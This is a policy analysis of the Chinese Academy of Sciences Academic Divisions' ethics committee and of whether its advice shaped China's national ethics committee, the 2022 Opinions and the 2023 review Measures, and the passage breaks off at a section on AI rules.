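# The ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Academic Divisions and its influence on China's technology ethics rules

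## What is the academicians' ethics committee, and how does its advice reach the government?

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is China's national academy for the natural sciences. It runs research institutes, universities and companies, and has an elected membership of senior scientists, called academicians. They form the Academic Divisions (学部), a body that groups them by discipline, elects new members and advises the state on science and technology. One of the Divisions' standing committees deals with ethics. It writes the members' code of conduct, takes complaints against them and commissions research on the ethical problems of new technology.

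Since 2019, the Chinese state has built a national system of research ethics rules, which is headed by a national committee and requires risky projects to be reviewed. Whether the academicians' committee helped shape those rules is an open question. Answering it requires knowing what the committee does and how its advice could reach the people who write the rules.

### How the academicians became advisers

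The Divisions began in June 1955 with 233 members, who directed the academy's institutes and formed the core of the group that drew up China's twelve-year science plan in 1956. In *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献*, the academy's own historian, 王 (2025), dates the change in their role to January 1984, when Vice-Premier Fang Yi told the members' assembly that it would stop being the academy's highest decision-making body and become the state's highest advisory body on science and technology. 王 thinks the Divisions lost their direct tie to the academy's headquarters and institutes in the process.

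The academicians' standing as advisers rests largely on a few proposals that the state took up. In 1981, 89 members asked for a public fund for basic research, which grew into the National Natural Science Foundation in 1986. In March 1986, four members wrote to Deng Xiaoping about keeping up with foreign high technology, and the State Council, China's cabinet, drew up the "863" research programme in response. A letter from six members in 1992 led to the founding of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 1994. None of these proposals concerned ethics, and all are more than thirty years old.

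For the recent past, 王 counts nearly 400 consultation reports and proposals in about ten years. 王 also says in general terms that the state seeks the academicians' views on major decisions and science legislation, but names no law on which it has done so. The essay appeared in an anniversary issue of the academy's journal that the Divisions' own bureau helped to organise, so one would expect it to mention any success.

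### The committee's tasks and its name

The Divisions' presidium decided in November 1996 to set up the ethics committee. Its Chinese title is 学部科学道德建设委员会, roughly "the Academic Divisions' committee for building scientific morality". The official English name, "Scientific Ethical Construction Committee", is a word-for-word translation and hard to follow, so this report uses "the Divisions' committee".

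According to CASAD's *Enforcement of Scientific Ethics* (CASAD is the Divisions' English abbreviation), the committee has three tasks:

- promoting good conduct and research integrity, meaning honesty in doing and reporting research, among the members;
- writing and revising the members' codes of conduct, and investigating breaches;
- organising and carrying out research on science and technology ethics.

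The list leaves out advising the government, which CASAD describes in a separate entry, *Consultation and Evaluation*. That entry covers projects that the Divisions start themselves, tasks that others entrust to them and "decision support to the government". A different standing committee handles this work, so a study of, say, embryo research probably has to pass from one committee to another to become formal advice. Neither description explains how that happens.

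The work on academicians' conduct is the best documented. The Divisions adopted a self-discipline code in 2001, a procedure for handling breaches in 2004 and a fuller code in 2014. A stricter version followed in August 2023, with 33 rules for the academy's more than 800 academicians, as Sixth Tone's *China's Top Science Body to Experts* reported. Members may no longer comment on subjects outside their expertise, and their public statements must fit the general policy of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Their speeches are therefore hard to use as evidence of influence, because an academician who must follow the Party's line in public will sound like government policy whether or not they helped shape it.

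Two other CAS bodies are easy to confuse with the Divisions' committee:

- The academy's review committee (院科技伦理委员会) supervises ethics review, the examination of a research project before it starts for risks to people, animals, society or the environment, in the academy's institutes, universities and companies.
- The CAS research integrity committee (科研道德委员会) deals with misconduct in the academy's institutes and sends them warnings.

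One such warning, the research integrity committee's (中国科学院科研道德委员会) *关于在生物医学研究中恪守科研伦理的诚信提醒* (2019), told institutes doing biomedical research to set up ethics committees and protect their independence. The research integrity committee was in its third term in 2025, according to the academy's supervision and audit website. The academy's Party leadership kept all three bodies separate in its October 2022 instructions on ethics (中国科学院党组, 2022) and left complaints against academicians to the Divisions' committee.

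The review committee's title translates literally as "Science and Technology Ethics Committee", so "the CAS ethics committee" in an English text could mean either body. An English page of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also mentions a "Science and Ethics Committee" that holds a general assembly in late June of even-numbered years. On the academy's Chinese site, 中国科学院学部 describes the academicians' General Assembly in almost the same terms. The English page is most likely a garbled adaptation of that text, so it is poor evidence that another committee exists.

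There is no sign of a reorganisation or a new name in 2026. A July newspaper article, *科学家精神领航，让科技向善而行* (胡, 2026), still used the committee's existing Chinese title and named Hu Haiyan as its director. In September, CASAD's *2026 International Symposium on Ethics in Science and Technology* (2026) still used the same English title. Another committee, on academic work and publication, also still had a director when the academicians met in July, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Members Convene in Beijing for Plenary Session* (2026).

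China did gain another body with a similar name, a national learned society for science and technology ethics (中国科技伦理学会), which held its founding meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026 (温 and 樊, 2026, *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*). The society answers to the China Association for Science and Technology and is separate from CAS.

### Research projects and a yearly symposium

Hu Haiyan, the committee's director, is an academician at the Beijing Institute of Technology who works on the dynamics of aircraft structures. In an interview of 24 March 2025 with 杨 and 武 (2025), *胡海岩：加强科技伦理治理 遴选培养优秀人才*, Hu spent two sentences on the ethics work, saying that the committee launches several research projects and hosts one symposium each year. Hu did not give a budget or name any report that had gone to the government. Hu discussed policy proposals as a hope for the Divisions' future, in which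 teams from several disciplines would study new problems and make forward-looking recommendations. Hu called the 2022 guidelines on ethics governance a milestone and discussed how to carry them out, but did not claim any part in writing them.

The project titles that 胡 lists include the ethics and oversight of infectious-disease emergencies, the regulation of research on human embryos and on chimeras (organisms with cells from more than one species), and the ethics of digital technology. Other projects are about research integrity, such as why misconduct takes different forms in medicine and in information science. These integrity projects have little to do with whether a line of research is acceptable, which is the main subject of the national ethics rules.

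The symposium, which began in 2011, has the same mixture. Its themes have included genetically modified organisms, stem cells, environmental ethics, open science, research evaluation and AI. The September 2025 meeting in Beijing, on research integrity in the age of AI, drew just over 70 people. CASAD's *Symposium on Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) reports a total of 14 meetings since 2011. That is one short of a meeting every year, so the "annual" series seems to have skipped a year.

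In 2024 the committee tried an international format for its symposium, in Shanghai, with more than ten well-known ethics scholars from abroad. Hu was pleased with the result and said there was agreement on several points in medicine and AI. The symposium is now international every second year, and CASAD has announced the next international meeting for November 2026 in Haikou, Hainan.

According to the Haikou announcement, the CAS Research Center of Scientific Norms and Ethics was to organise the meeting jointly with Hainan Medical University. The centre's name suggests that it might also do research for the committee, but organising this symposium is the only work for the committee that the Divisions have described.

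### The routes that advice can take

The most obvious starting point for the committee's advice is a commissioned study. The committee chooses a topic, academicians and ethicists write the study, and the findings may then be passed on. The public can usually learn the study's title, but for the ethics projects there is no published list of who received the findings.

The committee's advice formally reaches the government through consultation reports. 王 writes that leaders of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, along with the ministries concerned, have given these reports their attention. According to 中国科学院学部, the Divisions' bureau, a permanent office, organises the consultation work and handles the daily business of all the standing committees. The same staff therefore serve both the ethics committee and the consultation committee, which makes the bureau the most likely place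 for a study to become a report.

It is hard to find out how a finished report then gets from the bureau to a leader. The Chinese Academy of Engineering publishes management rules for its consultation projects, 中国工程院 (2025), which cover who approves the yearly budget, which committee manages which kind of project and where the money comes from (the central government). CAS does not appear to have made equivalent rules public.

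The academy eventually publishes some of the reports. Since 2009 it has collected its consultation reports and academicians' proposals in a yearly book series, which it renamed in 2026. The nineteenth volume, 中国科学院 (2026), has a preface dated June 2026 and opens with a report from 2020. One of the volume's studies, on how China manages money for basic research, came from a project that the Divisions set up in April 2017. The study used surveys, visits to researchers and comparisons with other countries, and it ended with recommendations. Outsiders had to wait years to read what the academicians were telling the government about research funding.

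The volume has 33 reports. If 2020 was an average year, with about 40 reports and proposals, that is most of the output, though readers cannot tell what the editors left out. The titles range from graphene to flood control, but none contains the word "ethics". The closest is a proposal for tighter regulation of assisted reproduction. The committee's work may rarely become a consultation report, or it may reach the government in some other form, but one volume is not enough to tell.

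The committee has its own new series of books on science and technology ethics. Hu Haiyan expressed hope that such publications would give theoretical support to China's system of ethics governance. Anyone can read these books, including officials, so it is difficult to trace who has used them.

Symposia are the most visible route, since the Divisions announce them and report on them. In 2022 the academy's Party leadership (中国科学院党组) called for a yearly ethics symposium to gather the views of academicians, technical experts and ethicists and turn them into policy recommendations "in various forms" (以多种形式), but did not specify the forms. The Divisions gave "suggestions" as an aim of the 2025 meeting and then reported what the speakers suggested, but did not say where those suggestions were sent.

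Finally, advice can reach the government through the academicians themselves, many of whom hold other posts. Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, was a main speaker at the 2025 symposium. Fourteen months later, Mei became the first president of the new national ethics society, which plans to advise on ethics standards, policies and legislation, according to 高 (2026), in *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长*. Someone in that position can pass ideas from one body to the other without any paperwork. Membership lists show who belongs to both, but not what they argued for in either place or on whose behalf.

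### The national system, and what would count as influence

The national system took shape within a few years. On 24 July 2019 China's leadership approved the plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (the National Committee). A Biosecurity Law took effect in 2021. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions), and in October CAS issued the instructions for its own institutes. In early 2023 the government issued ethics-review rules for life-science and medical research involving people. These apply to universities, research institutes and medical institutions, while rules from 2016 had covered only medical institutions. Ten bodies, including CAS, then jointly issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial),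 dated 7 September 2023 (the 2023 Measures). The 2023 Measures extend ethics review to other fields, including AI, and require expert re-review, a second examination by outside experts, for projects on an official list of high-risk activities. In July 2026 they were still listed first in 上海科技大学's *科技伦理相关规范和准则* (2026), a list of ethics rules for the university's researchers. The learned society of November 2026 carries out a proposal in the 2022 Opinions.

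Three kinds of evidence could connect the Divisions' committee to these events. The weakest is a formal channel, such as a seat on a drafting body or a report addressed to the leadership, which shows only that advice could have reached the government. Earlier advice in the same direction is stronger evidence, particularly if it is specific, because an unusual proposal that later appears in a regulation is hard to attribute to chance. A general call for stronger ethics oversight proves little when many others were making it. The strongest evidence is an official record that somebody used the advice, whether a leader's written instruction, a drafting note or a ministry's acknowledgement.

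The 863 programme has nearly all of these. A dated letter to a specific addressee made a definite proposal, and according to 王, the State Council drew up the programme based on it.

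## Did its advice help bring about the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee?

The Academic Divisions recommended a national ethics commission in 2017, about two years before China's leadership decided to create one. This is the best evidence that the academicians influenced the decision. However, there is no public sign that anyone in government used the recommendation, and a 2018 scandal explains the timing better.

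### The 2017 recommendation

The *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2017) appeared in the academy's English-language bulletin under the heading "Thinktank Reports". It came out of a study of bioethics and the life sciences that the Academic Divisions commissioned and the academician Lin Qishui led. The published text does not specify which of the Divisions' committees ran the study. The subject fits the ethics committee, but the heading suggests the separate consultation committee. No public source seems to settle the question, so the recommendation can safely be attributed only to the Divisions.

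Lin's team had four complaints about ethics review in China. Review had often become a formality. Foreign researchers behind a multi-site drug trial could pick which Chinese institution reviewed it, and find another if that one refused. Some Chinese researchers asked for a review only after finishing their experiments, when they were about to publish. Responsibility was also unclear, because a single review committee could answer to the health commission, the drug regulator and the administration for traditional medicine.

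The team also objected that nobody supervised the review committees. The United States, Britain and Sweden had agencies for this, while China left its committees to work "in good conscience". If two committees disagreed about a project, no one had the authority to decide between them. The third complaint was that China had no standard review procedure, so committees judged research by different criteria. The last was that China had no national law on ethics review. Government departments had written all the existing rules, each for its own field.

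The team proposed a permanent National Bioethics Commission that would report directly to the State Council. It suggested housing the commission in the State Council's Legislative Affairs Office or its research centre, because fields such as stem-cell research fell under several ministries. Sub-commissions would cover topics such as genetic resources, laboratory animals, clinical research, stem cells, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and food safety. Members would serve five-year terms and include scientists, lawyers, psychologists, administrators and representatives of social organisations. Departmental, regional and institutional committees would sit below the commission in a hierarchy with clear lines of supervision.

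### The gene-edited babies

On 26 November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. By the next day, officials had denounced the work and more than 100 scientists had signed an open letter against it. *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* (Shepherd and Ruwitch, 2018) reported that a hospital linked to the research suggested the ethics approval for the work had been forged. A preliminary investigation by Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had deliberately evaded supervision, according to The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*.

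The case still fits the complaints made in 2017, although it involved a forged approval rather than a careless review. Lin's team had noted that institutions seldom filed their reviews with any outside authority, so a forgery at one hospital could easily go unnoticed.

After the scandal, ethics review was a problem for the national leadership as well as for bioethicists. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, which is separate from CAS, responded within days with a statement, *Gene-edited babies*, in which Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2018) called for scientists and the government to agree on policies for such technologies. In April 2019 China's legislature received draft laws to tighten control of research on human genes and embryos (Zhang 2019, *Draft laws for ethical science handed up*).

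*Research ethics* (Jia, 2020), the record of a discussion among scientists and ethicists, quotes Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as saying that "the ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences" and the China Association for Science and Technology had both called for a top-level expert group after the scandal. It is unclear which committee Duan meant. It may have been the Divisions' committee, but the academy's research integrity committee was also dealing with bioethics in those months, and sent biomedical institutes its warning on 30 April 2019. Even if Duan meant the Divisions' committee, it was not alone in making the appeal, and Duan did not say that the appeal led to the decision.

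### How the state set up the National Committee

On 24 July 2019, a Party commission on reform approved the plan to found the committee. Xi Jinping chaired the meeting, according to Xinhua's report. According to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会* (2019), the committee was to make the governance of science and technology more comprehensive and better coordinated, with more detailed rules. Jia (2019), in *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal*, described its job as advising the government on research-ethics regulations.

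The government did not publish the plan, and China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019) reported that it had still released no details four weeks later. In the discussion that Jia recorded, Duan said the committee's membership was almost complete but its exact functions and jurisdiction were "still under discussion". The leadership had therefore approved the body before settling exactly what it would do, which left some room for outside advice on its design.

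Sources differ on when the National Committee was established. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* gives October 2019, while Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, gives 2020. The earlier date may mark a formal order and the later one the start of the committee's work. The difference matters little here, because the political decision came before both dates.

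The national committee has three sub-committees, for life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence. None of these accounts lists its members or describes its secretariat, so it is unclear from them whether anyone from the Divisions' committee had a seat. According to the translator's summary of the 2022 Opinions, the Ministry of Science and Technology has the overall oversight role in ethics review.

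The 2021 revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law, China's basic law on scientific work, gave the National Committee a statutory basis, according to Zhang's 2026 review. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* reports that the revision also lets the science ministry list people and organisations that violate research ethics in a database of serious breaches of trust. The law therefore partly addresses the 2017 complaint about the missing statute. But plans to add ethics to the law were already under discussion when Duan spoke, and Duan credited them to a recent seminar on the revision, without mentioning the Divisions.

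The National Committee can evidently approve draft rules. According to the official notice for the early-2023 rules on research involving people, the committee deliberated on and passed the rules, and the State Council then agreed to their release. The health commission and three other government departments, rather than the committee, issued them.

### The Divisions' symposium in the summer of 2019

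At about the time of the July decision, the Divisions held their 2019 ethics symposium on how China should respond to ethical problems in science and technology in an international context. Xu Zhihong, an academician, made the proposal closest to what the state was doing. According to 方's (2019) Guangming Daily report, *科学研究怎样守好伦理之门*, he wanted the government to set clear penalties, create a national authority with legal powers and organise an ethics committee across ministries.

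The date of the symposium is uncertain. The online copy of the newspaper report is time-stamped 1 August 2019, eight days after the leadership approved the plan, and says only that the symposium took place "recently" (日前). The speakers it quotes do not mention the decision, and Xu spoke as though no such body were planned. This suggests the symposium took place before 24 July, or at least before the news had spread, but the newspaper may have left out remarks about the decision.

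The uncertainty does not matter much, because a plan ready for approval on 24 July must have been in preparation for some time, and a speech earlier in July would probably have come too late to prompt it. The symposium could still have affected the details, because officials had not yet fixed the committee's functions. But Xu's main request went further than the eventual arrangement, at least for the 2023 rules, which the ministries kept the legal authority to issue.

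Other speakers talked more about problems than institutions. Zhang Zhaoxiang, of the academy's Institute of Automation, warned that AI can pick up prejudice from the people who label its training data. If labelers keep linking women with housework, a system may mistake a picture of a man doing housework for one of a woman cooking. Zhang also worried that young people would become more comfortable with robots than with other people. Li Dongfeng, a biologist at South China Normal University, said that ethics committees at every level should write rules for research in advance, and that it should be clear who supervises and what happens when something goes wrong. This was close to the 2017 argument, but many people were making it by the time Li spoke.

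### How the proposal compares with the result

The National Committee resembles the 2017 proposal in outline but differs from it in most of the details.

| | The 2017 proposal | The National Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bioethics, broadly understood | All of science and technology |
| Place in government | Under the State Council and reporting directly to it | Founding plan approved by a Party commission; science ministry oversees ethics review overall |
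| Sub-committees | One for each of several topics, such as stem cells or food safety | Life sciences, medicine and AI |
| Powers | Promote legislation, advise on major decisions, write principles for review committees and supervise the system | Guide and coordinate governance; approve draft rules that ministries issue |
| Terms of office | Five years | Not given in the published accounts |

The national committee resembles the one Lin's team proposed in being a national body, having specialised sub-committees and helping to make rules. Almost anyone would have proposed these features. Lin's team took them partly from abroad, citing national commissions in the United States, Germany, Britain and Denmark.

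The state followed the more distinctive parts of the proposal less closely. The team wanted many narrow sub-commissions, but the state created three very broad ones. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a later article on biomedical research, criticises the breadth of the sub-committees' remits and suggests adding working groups for specific technologies. It also urges provinces and cities to create their own ethics committees faster. Both ideas were in the 2017 recommendation, so the state had evidently not carried them out in full when the article appeared.

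The clearest difference is AI, which became the subject of one of the three sub-committees although Lin's team had not listed it as a topic for a sub-commission. Someone other than Lin's team must have widened the plan from bioethics to technology in general.

### Other explanations for the decision

The He Jiankui scandal is the most convincing explanation for the timing. The recommendation had been public for about two years without any visible result, whereas the leadership approved the founding plan eight months after the scandal. China had often made biotechnology rules in response to specific events or concerns. Zhang's 2026 review traces the 1998 rules on human genetic resources to concern over joint American and Chinese gene-collection projects. The 2004 regulations on laboratory safety followed the SARS epidemic and infections in laboratories.

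A scandal puts pressure on officials to act but does not determine what they do. Officials who needed a plan quickly in early 2019 might well have looked for an existing one, and the Divisions had one. The academy's bulletin has an online copy of the *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* dated 1 March 2019, in the middle of those eight months, but that may be only the date on which somebody uploaded an old article. The text still refers to the National Health and Family Planning Commission, which China had replaced in 2018, so nobody had revised it for the new debate.

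Medical ethicists were pressing for much the same thing, and some of them were closer to the ministries. Zhai Xiaomei, who co-wrote the medical academy's statement, was deputy director of the health commission's expert committee on medical ethics. Zhai told China Daily in August 2019 that there had "long been calls" for a top-level committee and, like Lin's team, blamed gaps in supervision on departments having different rules. That May, Zhai and three other ethicists had published an article in *Nature* asking for clearer rules and severe punishment. China Daily's summary of the article does not mention a national committee, so the article is better evidence of pressure for reform than of where the committee's design came from.

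The ethicists and the academicians were also in contact with each other. Zhai spoke at the Divisions' 2019 symposium, where participants discussed how ethical judgements of a new technology change as it becomes safer. Ideas could have passed between the two groups in either direction, so it is hard to credit the Divisions with a proposal that both groups supported.

Foreign examples could have influenced officials with or without the academicians' help. Zhai expected the new body to have functions similar to those of the American and British national ethics committees. Lin's team had described such bodies in some detail, but their existence was public knowledge, so a resemblance to them is weak evidence of who brought the idea to the government.

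The ministries also had their own plans. In Jia's discussion, Zhai said the government had already decided to send riskier research to provincial or ministerial committees because the quality of institutional committees was so uneven. The science ministry had also set up an expert committee on AI governance, which published its principles on 17 June 2019, five weeks before the leadership approved the founding plan. The AI sub-committee more likely came from the ministry's existing interest in AI than from a recommendation about bioethics.

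## What part does it have in the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 review Measures?

Neither the 2022 Opinions nor the 2023 Measures mentions the Divisions' committee, and neither gives academicians a special role. The committee could still have influenced the two texts before publication, but evidence of this would have to come from their content or from the people involved.

### What the Opinions set up

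The Opinions are a policy document rather than a law. Their five principles are that research should advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life, be fair, keep risks under control and be open. Respect for life includes a participant's right to know about the research and to choose whether to take part.

The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council put the National Committee in charge of guiding and coordinating the system. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the committee's secretariat from day to day. The committee's member institutions write ethics rules, supervise reviews and promote education within their own responsibilities. The Opinions do not list those institutions, so they do not show whether CAS is one.

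Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have the main responsibility for their own research. Those doing sensitive work in fields such as medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee and let it work independently. Learned societies are to encourage self-discipline among researchers and explain ethical issues to the public. The Opinions also promise support for institutions, think tanks and societies that study ethical problems before they become urgent. This provision is the closest to the work of the Divisions' committee, but it would apply equally to a university ethics centre.

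The public record suggests that the science ministry wrote the Opinions. It released a draft in July 2021, and three ministry officials explained the final version in *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022), a China Daily report that the Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted. The report also quoted Zhai Xiaomei, a medical ethicist who had spoken at the Divisions' 2019 symposium and was by then a member of the National Committee. Zhai is a possible link between the Divisions and the National Committee but, as an adviser to the health commission, did not need the Divisions to reach the government.

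### How review works under the Measures

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) turned these general instructions into a procedure, which took effect on 1 December that year. The procedure applies to research on people, including work that uses only their tissue samples or personal data, and to research on laboratory animals. Other projects need review if they could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An AI project can therefore need review even without human participants.

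A review committee must have at least seven members, including scientists, specialists in ethics and law, and people from outside the institution. The institution registers the committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up and reports on its work every March. An institution without a suitable committee must commission another one in writing.

Researchers assess the risks of their project. If the project needs review, its leader submits the research plan, the sources of funding and data, any consent forms and a plan for emergencies. At least five committee members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to the decision, normally within 30 days. For algorithms, the committee checks how the researchers handle data and whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It checks approved projects again, usually at least once a year.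 Two members can review low-risk projects, and emergency reviews should take no more than 72 hours.

Seven kinds of research also need expert re-review:

- creating new species that could have a major effect on human health, values or the environment;
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into animals in the womb;
- basic research that alters the genetic material of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos;
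- clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illnesses;
- developing human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- developing algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

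The last three entries concern AI. The embryo and stem-cell entries overlap with studies that the Divisions' committee has commissioned, but embryo editing would probably have been on the list anyway after the He Jiankui scandal.

An institution's own committee can only provisionally approve a listed project. The institution must then apply for re-review to the responsible provincial or national department, which appoints at least five outside experts. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, and the department should normally reply within 30 days. Follow-up checks take place at least every six months. An institution may skip re-review if the project already needs another government approval that covers ethics.

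Researchers and institutions face punishment for forging an approval, starting without one or going beyond what the committee allowed. Committee members are liable if they help to falsify an application or show favouritism. The Measures set no fines of their own, so the authorities have to punish offenders under other laws and rules.

### What the academy's signature shows

According to the notice issuing the Measures, the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, had approved them. CAS (中国科学院) is sixth in the list of issuers, but the Measures' articles do not mention the academy.

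By signing, CAS accepted the rules and took some responsibility for carrying them out. Its officials probably saw a draft and could comment on it, but the signature does not show who commented or whether the text changed as a result. The agriculture ministry also signed, and its signature is not evidence that it wrote the entry on brain-computer interfaces.

The science ministry has a much better claim to having written the Measures. It published a draft in April 2023, the notice carries its document number, and only it may interpret them. It also publishes the high-risk list, although the Opinions had assigned the National Committee to draw one up.

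If CAS did send comments, its Supervision and Audit Bureau most likely wrote them, since the academy had already put that bureau in charge of its ethics governance. A different bureau serves the Divisions.

Even a seat on the National Committee might have given an academician little control over the final text. The February 2023 rules on medical research record that the National Committee passed them, but the September notice mentions only the Party commission's approval. Under the Measures, the ministry should listen to the National Committee's "professional and academic advice" on important matters of supervision.

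### How the academy divided the work

In the academy's own instructions of 12 October 2022, its Party leadership (中国科学院党组) gave the academy's review committee most of the authority over ethics within CAS. Institutes must register their ethics committees with it, renew the registration every three years and report to it each January. An institute with an unregistered committee may not take on ethically sensitive projects. Researchers who lose an appeal at their institute can take the case to the review committee, which also organises the re-review of high-risk projects.

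Six headquarters offices, including the bureau that serves the Divisions, share responsibility with the institutes for research on ethics. They are to study the likely problems of new technologies, suggest ethical standards and identify where China needs legislation. The instructions call for academicians to play a "leading role" (引领作用) in ethics governance. They also describe the yearly symposium and the policy advice it should produce.

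That passage is the best evidence in any of these documents that the academy wanted academicians to influence policy. It came seven months after the Opinions, so it cannot have influenced them, but six months before the draft Measures. In those six months the Divisions could have used it to send the ministry suggestions, but none are public. The passage refers to academicians in general, not to the Divisions' committee.

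The committee itself appears only in the section on violations, where it accepts "complaints or reports" (投诉或举报) that an academician has broken ethics rules. It then asks the department or institution that employs the academician to establish the facts, and deals with confirmed violations under the existing rules. The committee was already doing similar disciplinary work.

### An example: an algorithm that steers public opinion

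Suppose a CAS institute wants to build a system that detects rumours online and promotes posts that correct them. The system could steer public opinion, so it falls under the sixth entry on the high-risk list. The institute would also have to follow *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), a separate set of AI review rules that has applied since March 2026 and adds detail to the Measures.

1. The project leader assesses the risks and applies to the institute's ethics committee, explaining how the algorithm works, where the data come from and who will use the system.
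2. The committee decides whether the project is on the high-risk list. At least five members meet to consider such matters as bias, privacy and whether users can override the system. They have 30 days.
3. If they approve the project, the institute applies for expert re-review. Under the AI rules, research institutions directly under central state bodies apply to the national department responsible for them, while most others apply to their province.
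4. A panel of at least five outside experts checks the first review and replies within another 30 days. The institute's committee bases its final decision on the panel's opinion.
5. The institute registers the approved project on the national platform within 30 days, and its committee checks the project at least every six months.

It is unclear who would appoint the panel in the third step. In its 2022 instructions, the academy assigned re-review to its own review committee. The later rules define the responsible department as one under the State Council, but don't specify whether the academy counts as one for its own institutes.

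The institute would also not need the panel's re-review if it had to file the system under the rules for recommendation algorithms or generative AI and that process already included an ethics check. The industry ministry's science and technology department (工业和信息化部科技司, 2026) says in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* that the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

The Divisions' committee has no part in these steps. It would become involved only if the person accused of breaking the rules were an academician. Individual academicians could sit on the panel, which needs experts of high academic standing, but they would not represent the committee.

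### Comparing the rules with the 2017 complaints

The Divisions' 2017 recommendation is the most obvious possible source of ideas in the Measures. Most of its complaints about ethics review have some counterpart there.

| Complaint in 2017 | Provision in the Measures | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign sponsors could choose their reviewer and try another after a refusal | International projects need approval in each partner's country; applicants must report earlier reviews | Partly: sponsors can still choose their Chinese partner |
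| Some researchers applied only after finishing their experiments | Penalties for starting without approval | Well |
| One review committee could answer to several regulators | Each institution is responsible for its reviews; the science ministry gives overall guidance | Poorly: the other regulators keep their powers |
| Nobody supervised the review committees | Registration, yearly reports and government supervision | Well |
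| Nobody could settle disagreements between committees | Expert re-review of listed projects | Partly: other appeals go back to the same committee |
| There was no standard procedure | A common procedure for all fields | Well |

The rules and the academicians' views match most closely on the most general points, which many people were making. The duty to report earlier reviews is more specific, and would help a review committee notice that another had refused the project. But an experienced official could have thought of this simple precaution without the academicians' help.

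A ministry adapting the existing medical rules for other fields could have produced most of the Measures without reading the 2017 recommendation. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, 周, 孙 and 周 (2024) compare the Measures with the medical rules of February 2023 and find that the drafters adjusted the procedure to suit institutions outside medicine. The medical rules required votes from more than half of all committee members, whereas the Measures require two-thirds of those present. In a committee of 15, the minimum falls from eight votes to four if only five members attend.

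In *中国科技伦理治理的问题挑战及对策建议*, 宋, 霍 and 邓 (2024), who work at the ministry's evaluation centre, identify the same weaknesses: incomplete rules, inadequate supervision and a lack of standard review. They submitted the article in June 2023, two months after the ministry published its draft, so it was not a source for the draft. But it shows that the academicians were not alone in this view.

Expert re-review is the most distinctive part of the Measures, and the ministry had closer models for it than the hierarchy of committees that the Divisions proposed. Zhai had already described a government decision to send riskier research to provincial or ministerial committees. 周 and colleagues also point to similar arrangements in the European Union, Britain and the United States.

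### Hu Haiyan's view of the Opinions

In a March 2025 interview, Hu Haiyan called the Opinions a milestone and said that better governance, more ethics teaching and more research were needed to carry out the Opinions. Hu suggested, for example, that institutions include ethics review in the criteria for job assessments and promotions. Hu said that all medical students received ethics teaching, but that coverage was patchier in science, engineering and agriculture, partly because there were too few teachers.

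When the interviewers asked what role the committee should play in national ethics governance, Hu did not mention any part in drafting the Opinions. This is mild evidence against the committee having had a large role in them. Hu may have thought it improper for an academician to take credit for a Party document, but was evidently willing to talk about academicians' influence. Later in the same interview, Hu credited the Divisions' scientists with forward-looking policy proposals at the time of the 863 programme and other national projects.

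### Criticism and later changes

Seven years after the Divisions complained that ethics review was often a formality, 周 and colleagues made the same complaint. They describe committees that approve applications without examining them because researchers have to meet funding deadlines. The Measures had been in force for only a few months when the article appeared, so it is better evidence that the problem existed before the Measures than that the Measures failed.

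Some of the criticism concerns the system's design. Hospitals still answer to the health, drug and science authorities, and may face repeated inspections. They may also have to register the same project twice, because the health commission already has its own platform. Institutions have to assess ethical risk, but 周 and colleagues found few established methods for measuring it.

They also worry about expert re-review, which depends on institutions reporting their own high-risk projects. Researchers may hide such projects to avoid the extra scrutiny, or fail to recognise them. Panels in different places could apply different standards, and the conflict-of-interest rules rely heavily on the experts' honesty. Most companies in AI and other new fields had not set up an ethics committee, and some institutions that knew they needed one were deliberately avoiding it.

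周 and colleagues suggest regional committees for small research institutes and better coordination of inspections by the national or provincial ethics committees. Both suggestions resemble the 2017 recommendation. If the Divisions' advice did reach the drafters, the drafters left some of its main proposals for later.

The government does not appear to have revised the Measures as a whole, and they still have "trial" in their title. The 2026 AI rules build on the Measures and repeat their three AI entries word for word. The 2026 rules also allow specialised centres to review projects for institutions that lack a suitable committee, which could help the small institutes that 周 and colleagues were concerned about. A centre may carry out a project's first review or its re-review, but not both.

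## Has it shaped China's rules on artificial intelligence?

Judging by the public record, the Divisions' committee has probably not shaped China's rules on AI. Other committees and ministries wrote the main rules on AI ethics, and they do not credit the committee with any part of them. The committee's recent discussion of AI has mostly been about scientists using it to write papers, whereas the rules mainly cover the AI systems that companies and researchers build.

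### What the committee has said about AI

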